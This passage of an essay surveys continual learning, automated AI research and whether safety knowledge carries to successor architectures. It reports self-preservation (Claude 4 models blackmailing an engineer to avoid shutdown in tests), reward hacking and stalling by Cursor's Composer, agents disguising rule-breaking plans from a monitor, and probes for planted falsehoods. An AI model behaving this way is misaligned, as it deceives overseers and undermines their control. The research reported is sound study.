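Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's knowledge must always be a rough approximation. In their view, an agent therefore has to keep adjusting to whichever part of the world it is in, and a bigger training set only delays the need to do so.

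Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. One is to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would then hardly move when a new example arrived, like w₁ in the last row of the table. The other is an algorithm called continual backprop. A network's random starting weights give it a variety of units to build on, but ordinary training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which are useful.

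Sutton and Javed have not yet shown that this works in a large language model. Sutton hopes to combine the two methods successfully within a couple of years. Javed thinks developers could use them in language models, but only by training a new model from scratch, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge. If he is right, a laboratory could not simply add continual learning to its best existing model.

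### Long context, notes and frequent retraining

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is necessary. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his view that learning from context falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. A context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day, which is longer than many employees need to learn a job. Models can also write notes to files and read them later, so they need not keep everything in context.

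Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, suggested to them a version of this view in which the weights hold the skills everyone needs and the context holds what is particular to one user. Javed replied that context is useful but some learning has to change the weights. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. It is hard to see how written notes could replace a skill that basic, though office work may rarely require such a deep change.

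The best evidence for frequent retraining comes from Cursor, which already updates its coding model, Composer, from the behaviour of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites and releases the new version if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

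In a controlled comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The gains were modest, but Jackson and colleagues achieved them with ordinary RL on an ordinary model. They also found that the rewards were noisy, so each update needed a large batch of data.

Javed accepts that Cursor's method is a form of continual learning but considers it very inefficient. Someone who wants to teach the model one particular thing competes with perhaps 100,000 other people whose data go into the same update. An update from one person's data alone would cause catastrophic forgetting. What the model learns in use also may not carry over to the next generation. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 checkpoint it had used for Composer 2, so it returned to a fixed base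 model instead of continuing from weights that had learned from users.

Frequent retraining looks sufficient for a company that serves many people with similar needs. The case for a new system is much stronger where one user needs the model to learn a skill that nobody else is teaching it. Nobody knows how much valuable work depends on such skills, but that amount matters more here than whether continual learning would be better in principle.

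### Test-time training

Test-time training lets a model change some of its weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the same signal as pretraining, next-token prediction, but apply it to the user's text:

W ← W − η ∇ℓ(W)

Here ℓ is the prediction loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. By the end of a long document, the changed weights contain a compressed version of it. The delta rule in linear attention updates a small memory in a similar way, but this method changes full-sized layers of the network.

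Updating after every token is slow and unstable, so the team averages the gradient over about 1,000 tokens. A sliding window of attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens. Only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

This method needs starting weights that predict well after the updates, which ordinary pretraining doesn't optimize for. The team therefore runs the updates during training and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the resulting loss. In a small experiment without attention layers, updating an ordinarily trained model hardly helped, but a model prepared in the new way did almost as well as one with full attention. An engineer who tried the idea on a standard model might well have abandoned it.

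At 3 billion parameters, test-time training gave a lower loss than full attention at every context length tested, up to 128,000 tokens, where it also ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at exact recall. When the team hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, full attention found it 99 per cent of the time and test-time training 6 per cent. As with MiniMax's hybrid, a good average score did not show that the model had lost a particular ability.

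Computation is another obstacle. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) warns that calculating full gradients through every adapted layer would be computationally demanding and stop chips from processing chunks of text in parallel. Tandon and colleagues limit the computation by updating only the later blocks.

Tandon and colleagues describe long-context modelling as a continual learning problem, but the learning in their experiments lasts for only one document. Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of learning from context because the knowledge disappears when the context does. A developer could save the changed weights and start the next document from them, but the model would then need to avoid forgetting the first, which is a much harder test.

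### Layers that learn at different speeds

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google propose, aims at more lasting memory. An ordinary transformer has two extremes: attention responds to every new token, and the feed-forward layers never change after training. The team replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of layers that update at different intervals. A layer with interval C changes once every C tokens:

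θ ← θ − η × (sum of the gradients over the last C tokens)

where θ stands for that layer's weights. In a million-token text, a layer with an interval of 512 changes about 1,950 times and one with an interval of 2,048 about 490 times. Fast layers adapt quickly and forget quickly, while slow layers keep knowledge for longer. If a fast layer loses something important, a slower one may still contain it, and in some versions of the design the fast layer can recover it from there.

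The team tested forgetting with two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. Models learned them from material in the context and then translated phrases into English. When an ordinary model learned both languages one after the other, its performance fell sharply, almost to its level from pretraining alone. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately. This is also some evidence against relying on long context, though the ordinary models were from the Llama 3 family and current leading models may do better.

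Hope combines these layers with a component that learns how to modify itself. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0 on a set of language and reasoning tests, against 53.4 for a transformer. The transformer was better at finding facts in a text, scoring 67.3 to Hope's 41.9 on one such test. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning* describes a follow-up that adds an offline "sleep" mode in which models consolidate new memories.

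For the language test, the team converted existing Llama 3 models instead of training new ones from scratch. The conversion took 15 billion tokens of further training, a tiny fraction of what pretraining uses. This counts against Javed's view that developers have to start again, although Oak Lab's algorithms are different and would change far more of the network. If conversion also works at large scale, builders could keep their base models and most of what they know about making them.

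Knowledge about components may not transfer so easily. Behrouz and colleagues argue that each architecture produces its own pattern of gradients, so an optimizer that suits one may not suit another. They expect builders to need optimizers designed for specific architectures. But they trained their own model, Hope, from scratch with standard AdamW, after tuning the optimizer's learning rate.

### Practices that assume fixed weights

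Continual learning would also affect how builders test, forecast, study and repair their models. Testing before release would still work fairly well if everyone shared one model. Cursor tests every version, but only with tests that finish within hours. The results of a two-week outside evaluation could be 67 versions out of date. If each user's copy learned separately, testing before release would cover only the starting point. Testers would also need to find out how the system changes, perhaps by giving it misleading material to learn from and retesting it. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of Trajectory recommends full traceability and tests drawn from real use. Trajectory has a commercial interest in this area, but the advice is sensible.

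Monitoring matters more when a system keeps learning, because faults can develop after release. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and the company noticed this only through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in simulated tasks. That seems right for faults that annoy users, but less so for faults they cannot see. Engineers with experience of reward hacking would at least know what to look for.

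Builders usually fit one curve to a training run and use it to forecast the result. This still works for learning before release. Above about 760 million parameters, models with test-time training improved with scale at much the same rate as models with full attention. The method fails as a long-range forecast after release, because users determine what the system learns from and there is no final step to predict. Builders could still plot scores over successive versions, as Cursor does, but the plot would be more useful for describing past versions than for predicting future ones.

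Individual learning would also end the practice of studying a single version. Javed expects different copies to learn different things from their different experiences. The founders of Engram, another new company, imagine in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that everyone will have a model that is always training. A researcher who explained a fault in one copy could not assume that the explanation held for the others. The problem is smaller if only part of the network changes. In a 760-million-parameter model, Tandon and colleagues let about 88 million weights change, or 12 per cent, so researchers could study the rest once for all copies. But changing 12 per cent of the weights might still alter behaviour a great deal.

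Going back to saved weights would still work for a system that keeps learning after release, but the developer would lose more by doing it. During pretraining, a rollback wastes only some computation, because the run can repeat the lost steps. After release, it would also erase anything useful the system had learned since the last save. The developer could repeat that learning from stored data, but only if users had allowed the company to keep it.

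### The builders who lead the search

Tworek's change of mind deserves some weight because he helped create the method he now considers insufficient. But he also has a new company to finance, just as Amodei has an existing one to defend. Researchers who think current methods are enough have little reason to leave and found a rival, so the founders' opinions are weak evidence of what most builders believe.

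Javed thinks the large laboratories are badly placed to make this change because a new approach would almost certainly perform worse at first, which they can't accept in their products. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, an expert faces the same choice, and a patient expert accepts the temporary loss. Tworek also blames competition and organisation more than ignorance. He told an interviewer that the major laboratories were all refining the same transformer technology and that their researchers preferred safe, short-term gains. On this account, builders may have the skills to develop a successor but not do so where they work now.

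The new companies disagree about which skills those are. Core Automation has hired experts in frontier models, optimization and systems engineering, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It evidently expects their knowledge to be useful even if transformers and current training methods are not. Oak Lab plans to stay small and to hire mainly people who have thought about its ideas for a long time.

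The experiments published so far support Core Automation's approach to hiring. Tandon and colleagues took their model designs and training settings from GPT-3 and Mamba, and used Chinchilla's rule to decide how much text to train on. Behrouz and colleagues reused Llama 3 and AdamW. But both teams were modifying familiar networks at a small scale, where existing knowledge was most likely to help. Oak Lab wants to replace much more, and it has not yet published a large system that would show how much existing knowledge its approach needs.

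## Systems designed largely by automated AI research

Core Automation hopes to find better learning algorithms and architectures than today's. Automated searches have already found improvements to both on a small scale, and AI systems now do a growing share of everyday research at leading companies. If AI systems designed most of a successor, people would have to learn about much of it by studying the finished system.

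### Reading, explaining and predicting

People can understand a design at three levels. They can read it if they can say what its parts are and what it computes. They can explain it if they know why it works. They can predict it if they know how it will behave in new conditions, such as at a larger size or on different data.

People can often describe a method or predict its results without being able to explain them. Any engineer can read the formula for weight decay, but many probably had the wrong explanation for its benefits. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from a curve that does not explain why loss falls with computation. Whether knowledge carries over to successor systems depends most directly on prediction, but an explanation can show where a prediction will stop holding. Yang's derivation does this for changes to the optimizer.

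### Primer's two reusable changes

In *Primer* (2021), David So, Wojciech Mańke and colleagues at Google searched for a transformer that would learn more from the same amount of computation. They wrote the transformer block as a short program of basic operations, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying by a table of weights. Attention was built from these operations rather than included as one of them, so the search could change its internal steps.

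The search evolved programs by copying a good one with a random change, training the copy and scoring it by how well it predicted text. Every program had the same budget of 24 chip-hours, so a change that slowed each training step could still score well if the model learned enough more per step. Training all 25,000 or so programs in full would have taken about 600,000 chip-hours. The team cut this to about 28,000 by dropping programs that scored in the worse half at a series of checkpoints, and by using seven hours of training as a stand-in for 24.

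The search began with copies of the ordinary transformer because random programs were nearly useless. Among random programs as long as a transformer, 78 per cent became numerically unstable within five minutes. The search was therefore improving a human design, which is one reason people could recognise the results.

The winning program needed less than half the transformer's computation to reach the same quality on the search task. The team then tested its changes separately:

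| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Square the output of the feed-forward layer's first step | Helped reliably, the most effective change |
| Mix each query, key and value with those of the two tokens before | Helped reliably |
| Make the feed-forward layer 12 times as wide as its input | Helped small models a lot, larger ones less |
| Rescale the output of attention with learned numbers | Helped, but worked only on texts of a fixed length |
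| Share some weights between queries and keys | Generally hurt |
| Multiply some internal values by −1.12 | No meaningful difference |

The two reliable changes are easy to state. With the first change, a 3 that the original feed-forward layer would leave alone becomes 9. The second replaces each entry of a query with a weighted sum:

new qₜ = a qₜ + b qₜ₋₁ + c qₜ₋₂

Here t is the token's position and a, b and c are learned weights. The same operation applies to keys and values. An engineer can add both changes to another team's transformer in a few lines of code.

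Primer's advantage also held in models much larger than those used in the search, which had about 35 million parameters. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched an established Google transformer with 4.2 times less computation. At 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the computation that an ordinary transformer needed for the same performance. The team had to train the larger models to find out that squaring still helped at those sizes and the very wide layer did not, because nobody could have learned this from reading the program.

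The explanations are still partial. So and colleagues point out that squaring is equivalent to one kind of gated feed-forward layer whose two weight matrices are equal, so it resembles a method that builders already knew worked. Mixing neighbouring tokens became better understood years after the search found it, when Allen-Zhu added a similar component to linear models. Those experiments suggest that the mixing makes nearby text easier to use.

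### AlphaEvolve's programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, also evolves programs, but a language model writes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system takes some of its better programs and has the model modify them. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. The system also preserves some variety in features such as length and complexity, so that the programs do not all become versions of one idea.

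AlphaEvolve's output is code, so a programmer can at least read it. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. The standard algorithm plays repeatedly, records how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts towards the actions that would have improved its results most. AlphaEvolve found a version that discounts earlier results by an amount that depends on how volatile the results are. The paper's summary calls the new mechanisms non-intuitive, but a specialist could understand this one from a one-sentence description and try it in another algorithm.

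Readable code can still be hard to understand. An evolved program may contain useless leftover operations, such as Primer's multiplication by −1.12, and someone has to test the program's parts to identify which ones are useless.

People also learn from setting up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and working out which scores would guide the system towards valid solutions. This knowledge about testing should carry over to other systems that search for a high score, and may become more valuable as machines get better at exploiting a badly chosen one.

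### A learning rule inside a neural network

People wrote the RL formulas that current builders use, such as GRPO's comparison of each answer with the others in its group. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a neural network replaced the human-written formula.

A population of agents, each a network of its own, plays many different games. The rule network processes each agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for what those outputs should have been. The agent adjusts its weights θ to get closer to the targets. The training software then calculates how the rule network's own weights, η, should change so that agents taught by it earn more:

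agent: θ ← θ − α × gradient of the distance between outputs and targets

rule: η ← η + β × gradient of the reward that agents earn after learning

Here α and β are the two step sizes. The agents' outputs include predictions whose meaning the researchers did not define in advance, so the rule network also determines what the agents learn to predict.

The abstract, quoted by Briefly, reports that the discovered rule beat all existing rules on a well-established Atari benchmark. The researchers had used the same games to discover the rule, so its results elsewhere are better evidence of how well it works. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule also worked on three game benchmarks that were not used to discover it, and a version discovered with a wider range of environments performed even better.

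Nobody can write this rule as a short formula. The researchers later found that some of the predictions with no preassigned meaning captured large upcoming rewards and how uncertain the agent's next choices would be. These findings begin to explain the rule, but if training went wrong, an engineer would still have to experiment to find the fault, rather than trace it through a formula as one can with GRPO's probability ratio.

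The rule is therefore hard to read, but other researchers can easily reuse it by copying the network, and they can test where it works. Such tests support predictions about similar games. They are weaker evidence about language models, since nobody knows which features of the games the rule depends on.

It is also unclear how much performance people would lose by insisting on a rule they could read. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that people often adapted RL algorithms from other kinds of learning, though these algorithms suited RL poorly, so there is probably room for machines to improve on them. But they add that researchers had done very little to compare ways of discovering new ones.

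### How much of the research AI does

People set a fixed goal for each of these three searches. Automated AI research at the leading companies is broader and covers much of the work that goes into a new model.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

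Claude led an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means roughly that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic's own model did the rating, but the increase over six months is very large.

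The index measures who does the work but not how well anyone understands it, since a supervisor might follow each step or look only at the final score. Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how much agents produce. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for another check, and a human reviews the roughly 50 with the highest priority. These reviews look for dangerous actions. Researchers presumably read far more of their own agents' work, but they cannot read all of it.

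Outsiders have even less evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

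Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. People outside the company often lack even the lowest level of understanding because they are not allowed to see the design.

### Research with a score and research without one

AI agents do research best when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score before trying again.

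For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low for a method that does well on one benchmark but very poorly on another. A method with shares of 0.64 and 0.01 on two benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.325 but a geometric mean of only 0.08.

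For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

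Another result casts more doubt on the value of experience. The team started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. Where trials are easy to run and the score is reliable, an experienced person's sense of where to begin may not help much. Researchers at frontier companies might have had better ideas, but there is no obvious reason the agents would have needed them more.

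In an early trial that came closer to building a successor, Claude Sonnet 5 created alignment training data for an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on the team's behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

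Judging research that has no score is much harder for AI systems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, and researchers rated them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The team kept only the 92 pairs that researchers had judged with strong confidence and rated at least two points apart out of five.

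The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Someone guessing at random would get 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so even the best model was less than two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A sample of 92 pairs is too small to rank the models reliably, but it gives no sign that strength on those tests brings good research judgement with it.

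A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the model had little room to think and no web search. The people and the model might both have done better with more effort. The labels also record which projects researchers preferred, not which would have succeeded, and experienced researchers can share the same mistaken view.

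*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025. The proposals covered many of the topics and general methods of 2026 papers but rarely their specific approaches. In a blinded expert review, they fell furthest short of the real papers on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so most of these ideas were probably not opportunities that people had overlooked.

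Smaller decisions seem to be easier for AI systems. At difficult points in real research sessions at Anthropic, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. For now, human judgement seems to matter most in deciding which large questions to pursue and what should count as success.

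### Losing and recovering understanding

Builders learn a lot from failed experiments. An engineer who has kept a training run going through dozens of loss spikes knows things about it that the final recipe leaves out. If agents run the experiments and people see only the winning design, people may lose that experience, and newcomers may never acquire it. They would then be in Kasper's position, working with a machine that looks familiar but without a feel for which part had become critical.

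People might also wrongly believe they understand a design. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that both people and AI agents miss. The paper is about alignment, where many tasks are vague and hard to supervise, but a wrong explanation of why a new architecture works could go unnoticed in the same way. Anthropic has described a future in which AI fully automates its own improvement and rare faults become "more frequent but less understood", according to The Decoder.

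Automated research could also leave better records than people do. Tunstall complained that human researchers omit most of the decisions that mattered. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every agent had to write a short paper before training, setting out its method, reasons and data. The system then froze the text so that the agent could not revise its explanation to fit the result. The experiment produced 1,601 of these papers, including those for methods that failed.

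The records also have limits. The methods grew more complicated during each run, and the papers were written before the results, so they cannot explain them. Some agents also tried to disguise plans that broke the rules, though a monitor compared each paper with the code. Still, the papers remain, unlike the unwritten knowledge a company loses when an engineer leaves.

Mathematics has an encouraging example of people coming to understand a result after a computer found it. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". The conjecture that they are, known as the Robbins conjecture, was unproved until 1996, when William McCune's theorem-proving program EQP found a proof. People could check each step, but the proof was hard to follow. Mathematicians later reworked it into a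 more readable form.

People probably could not digest a trained system as thoroughly as a mathematician can digest a proof. A mathematician who replaces ten lines of a proof with two can check that the shorter version is still a proof. A short description of billions of weights is only an approximation, and tests may miss the rare inputs for which the description is wrong. Oh and colleagues learned something useful about their rule network's predictions, but much less than a mathematician knows about a proof after working through it.

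The recipe for a system is more like a proof than its weights are. It is fairly short, and people can remove one part at a time to see what each contributes, as the Primer team did. This was practical because their models were small. For a frontier system, each removal could require another enormous training run, and MiniMax's experience shows that the effect that matters may not appear in a smaller model.

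AI can help with this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from scoring about 20 per cent in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published research from its code and data, to nearly solving the whole test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result does not explain it, but when AI can do so, the experiments that could explain it take much less human time. Available computation would still limit those experiments.

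Recovery also takes time, which companies in a race may not allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At an hour per paper, 20 people could read all 1,601 of the agents' short papers in about ten working days. They probably could not retrain a frontier model repeatedly, leaving out one new part each time, so they might end the wait able to read the design but not to predict how it would behave at the next scale.

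Pachocki has suggested a condition based on understanding instead of a fixed waiting period. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This suits the problem better, because nobody can say beforehand how long an unfamiliar design will take to understand. But it is harder to enforce, since outsiders can check whether 90 days have passed but would need access to the company's evidence to judge whether its researchers understood their model.

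## Whether knowledge of model behaviour and safety carries over

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would wait until they understood how their models behave. Building a strong model does not give them that understanding. Amodei has written that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". Builders can check most of what they know about capability by measuring a loss or a score, but knowledge of behaviour has to cover untested situations. A builder can therefore be very good at making a system capable and still be wrong about how it will act.

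A new use can make old safety knowledge inadequate even when the network is of a familiar kind, as happened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did other companies' models. Anthropic had trained the models successfully but did not at first know why they did this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the problem to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat but did not prepare them to act on their own through software tools.

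In a post quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, the task of making AI systems act on the values their developers intend. Smarter models will work in environments less and less like those they were trained in, and may not apply the values they learned in training. Builders also have to generalize from the models they have studied to the next one. A training method might make one model behave well almost everywhere and still fail on its successor.

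### Christiano's case for studying current methods

In 2016, a year before the transformer was introduced, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Prosaic AI alignment* that researchers should concentrate on the methods they already had. He used "prosaic" AGI to mean a system that can match human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by scaling up and refining known techniques, most likely with reinforcement learning.

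Christiano put the chance of this at only "more than 10 per cent", but he gave two other reasons for the priority. He argued that even a system built on new ideas would probably use many of the same techniques, and so raise some of the same problems. He also argued that safety work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, and that AI is most likely to be prosaic in that case.

He also gave a limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment is completely different for each possible design, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who prepare for that design alone will have done useful work with probability p, so

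greatest speed-up from knowing the design in advance = 1 / p

If p is 40 per cent, waiting for certainty would make the work at most 2.5 times as productive, which hardly justifies waiting. The argument against waiting is weaker if many details matter at once. If a successor could differ in four independent ways, each with an even chance, every combination would have a probability of 1/16, and waiting could make the work up to 16 times as productive. Christiano expected only large-scale architectural choices to matter much, and there are relatively few of those.

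Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning a prosaic system was probably impossible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem. If aligning one were impossible, people would need to know early, because they would have to rely on agreements not to build such systems.

Christiano has so far been right about how the strongest systems would develop, but less right that the details could wait. He expected that having the AI available might make researchers several times more efficient but would not give them the ideas they lacked. Yet the blackmail experiments needed models that could use tools and explain their choices, and some of the results surprised the people who ran them.

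### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects that large language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He thinks another kind of learning algorithm will, and he cites the human brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. On his account, the cortex is roughly one uniform algorithm that starts out random, with a design simple enough to fit in the genome. He says this algorithm lets people found companies and invent new sciences without anyone redesigning their brains for each task.

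If Byrnes's estimates are right, builders will have little chance to learn as they go. He guesses that one consumer graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks the new approach might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from first looking at all impressive to superintelligence. Nobody would have released weaker versions first, so there would be no equivalent of the years in which Anthropic found and corrected faults in Claude. He calls today's scaling curves "just irrelevant" to such a system and expects it to be far more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

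Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found so powerful a method. He points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that a large prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved with AI's help in November 2026. The long delay fits his view that important discoveries can take a long time, but AI's role in the proof makes it harder to accept his prediction that language models will contribute to the search for a new paradigm only as other research tools do.

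Others reply that a new paradigm might not be very new. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges AI methods in a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning and the transformer to chatbots and reasoning models. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it would share ancestors with language models. Byrnes answers this kind of argument by saying that learning algorithms can differ greatly. He points out that LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks but have different scaling curves.

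The family tree gives more reason to expect knowledge of how to train deep networks to carry over than knowledge of model behaviour. Training deep networks is an old branch that a successor would probably share. Most of what builders know about behaviour comes from newer branches, because it concerns assistants that first learned to imitate human writing. Anthropic has proposed a theory, the persona selection model, of why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs. If they are human-like because they learned to imitate people, a system that learned mainly from its own experience might not be. However, developers could combine a new algorithm with imitation of human text, and they would have good reason to if it improved performance.

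Christiano and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. Christiano allowed that new ideas might well be needed, and Byrnes encourages others to plan for the possibility that language models will reach AGI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

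### Interpretability tools on other architectures

Nobody can test Byrnes's prediction on a system that does not exist, but researchers have tested smaller changes in architecture. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, and most of its methods come from work on transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three of these methods on Mamba and RWKV, two designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

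One method, steering, changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers collect pairs of examples, such as a model agreeing and refusing to let its developers change how it speaks, and calculate

steering vector = average internal state with the behaviour − average without it

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a vector to the network's internal state as it runs. Paulo and colleagues compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in the transformer, and hardly affected flattery in either. Adding a vector to Mamba's fixed-size memory also worked, which isn't an option in an ordinary transformer.

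Another method, the tuned lens, trains a simple translator for each layer to show the network's prediction of the next token at that point. As in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The last experiment is the most relevant to safety. The team trained models to answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. It then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the internal state, on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob ones. A probe that worked would find the right answer inside a model that was giving the wrong one. A separate detector tried to tell from the internal state which character was in the prompt. These are three of the probing methods, averaged over the team's tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

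| Method | Right answer, Mamba | Right answer, transformer | Detector, Mamba | Detector, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The transformer's results would have roughly predicted Mamba's in every case, and the probes failed on the same tasks in both models, modular arithmetic and squaring. But the researchers had planted the falsehood themselves and knew which answers were right. With a deceptive successor, they would not know which answers were right.

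The tools probably carried over because they don't depend on attention. Paulo and colleagues note that the tuned lens relies on residual connections and on normalization at the start of each layer, and Mamba and RWKV have both. The altered residual connections in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 could disrupt the tuned lens more than removing attention, although they look like a smaller change.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether different architectures learn the same things. They compared a transformer of 160 million parameters, Pythia, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba trained on the same text. Individual neurons hardly matched at all. The team therefore used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that re-describe a layer's 768 numbers as a few active features out of 24,576. A feature might respond to a punctuation mark or to a theme. For each Pythia feature,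 the team searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens:

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia with Mamba | 0.74 |
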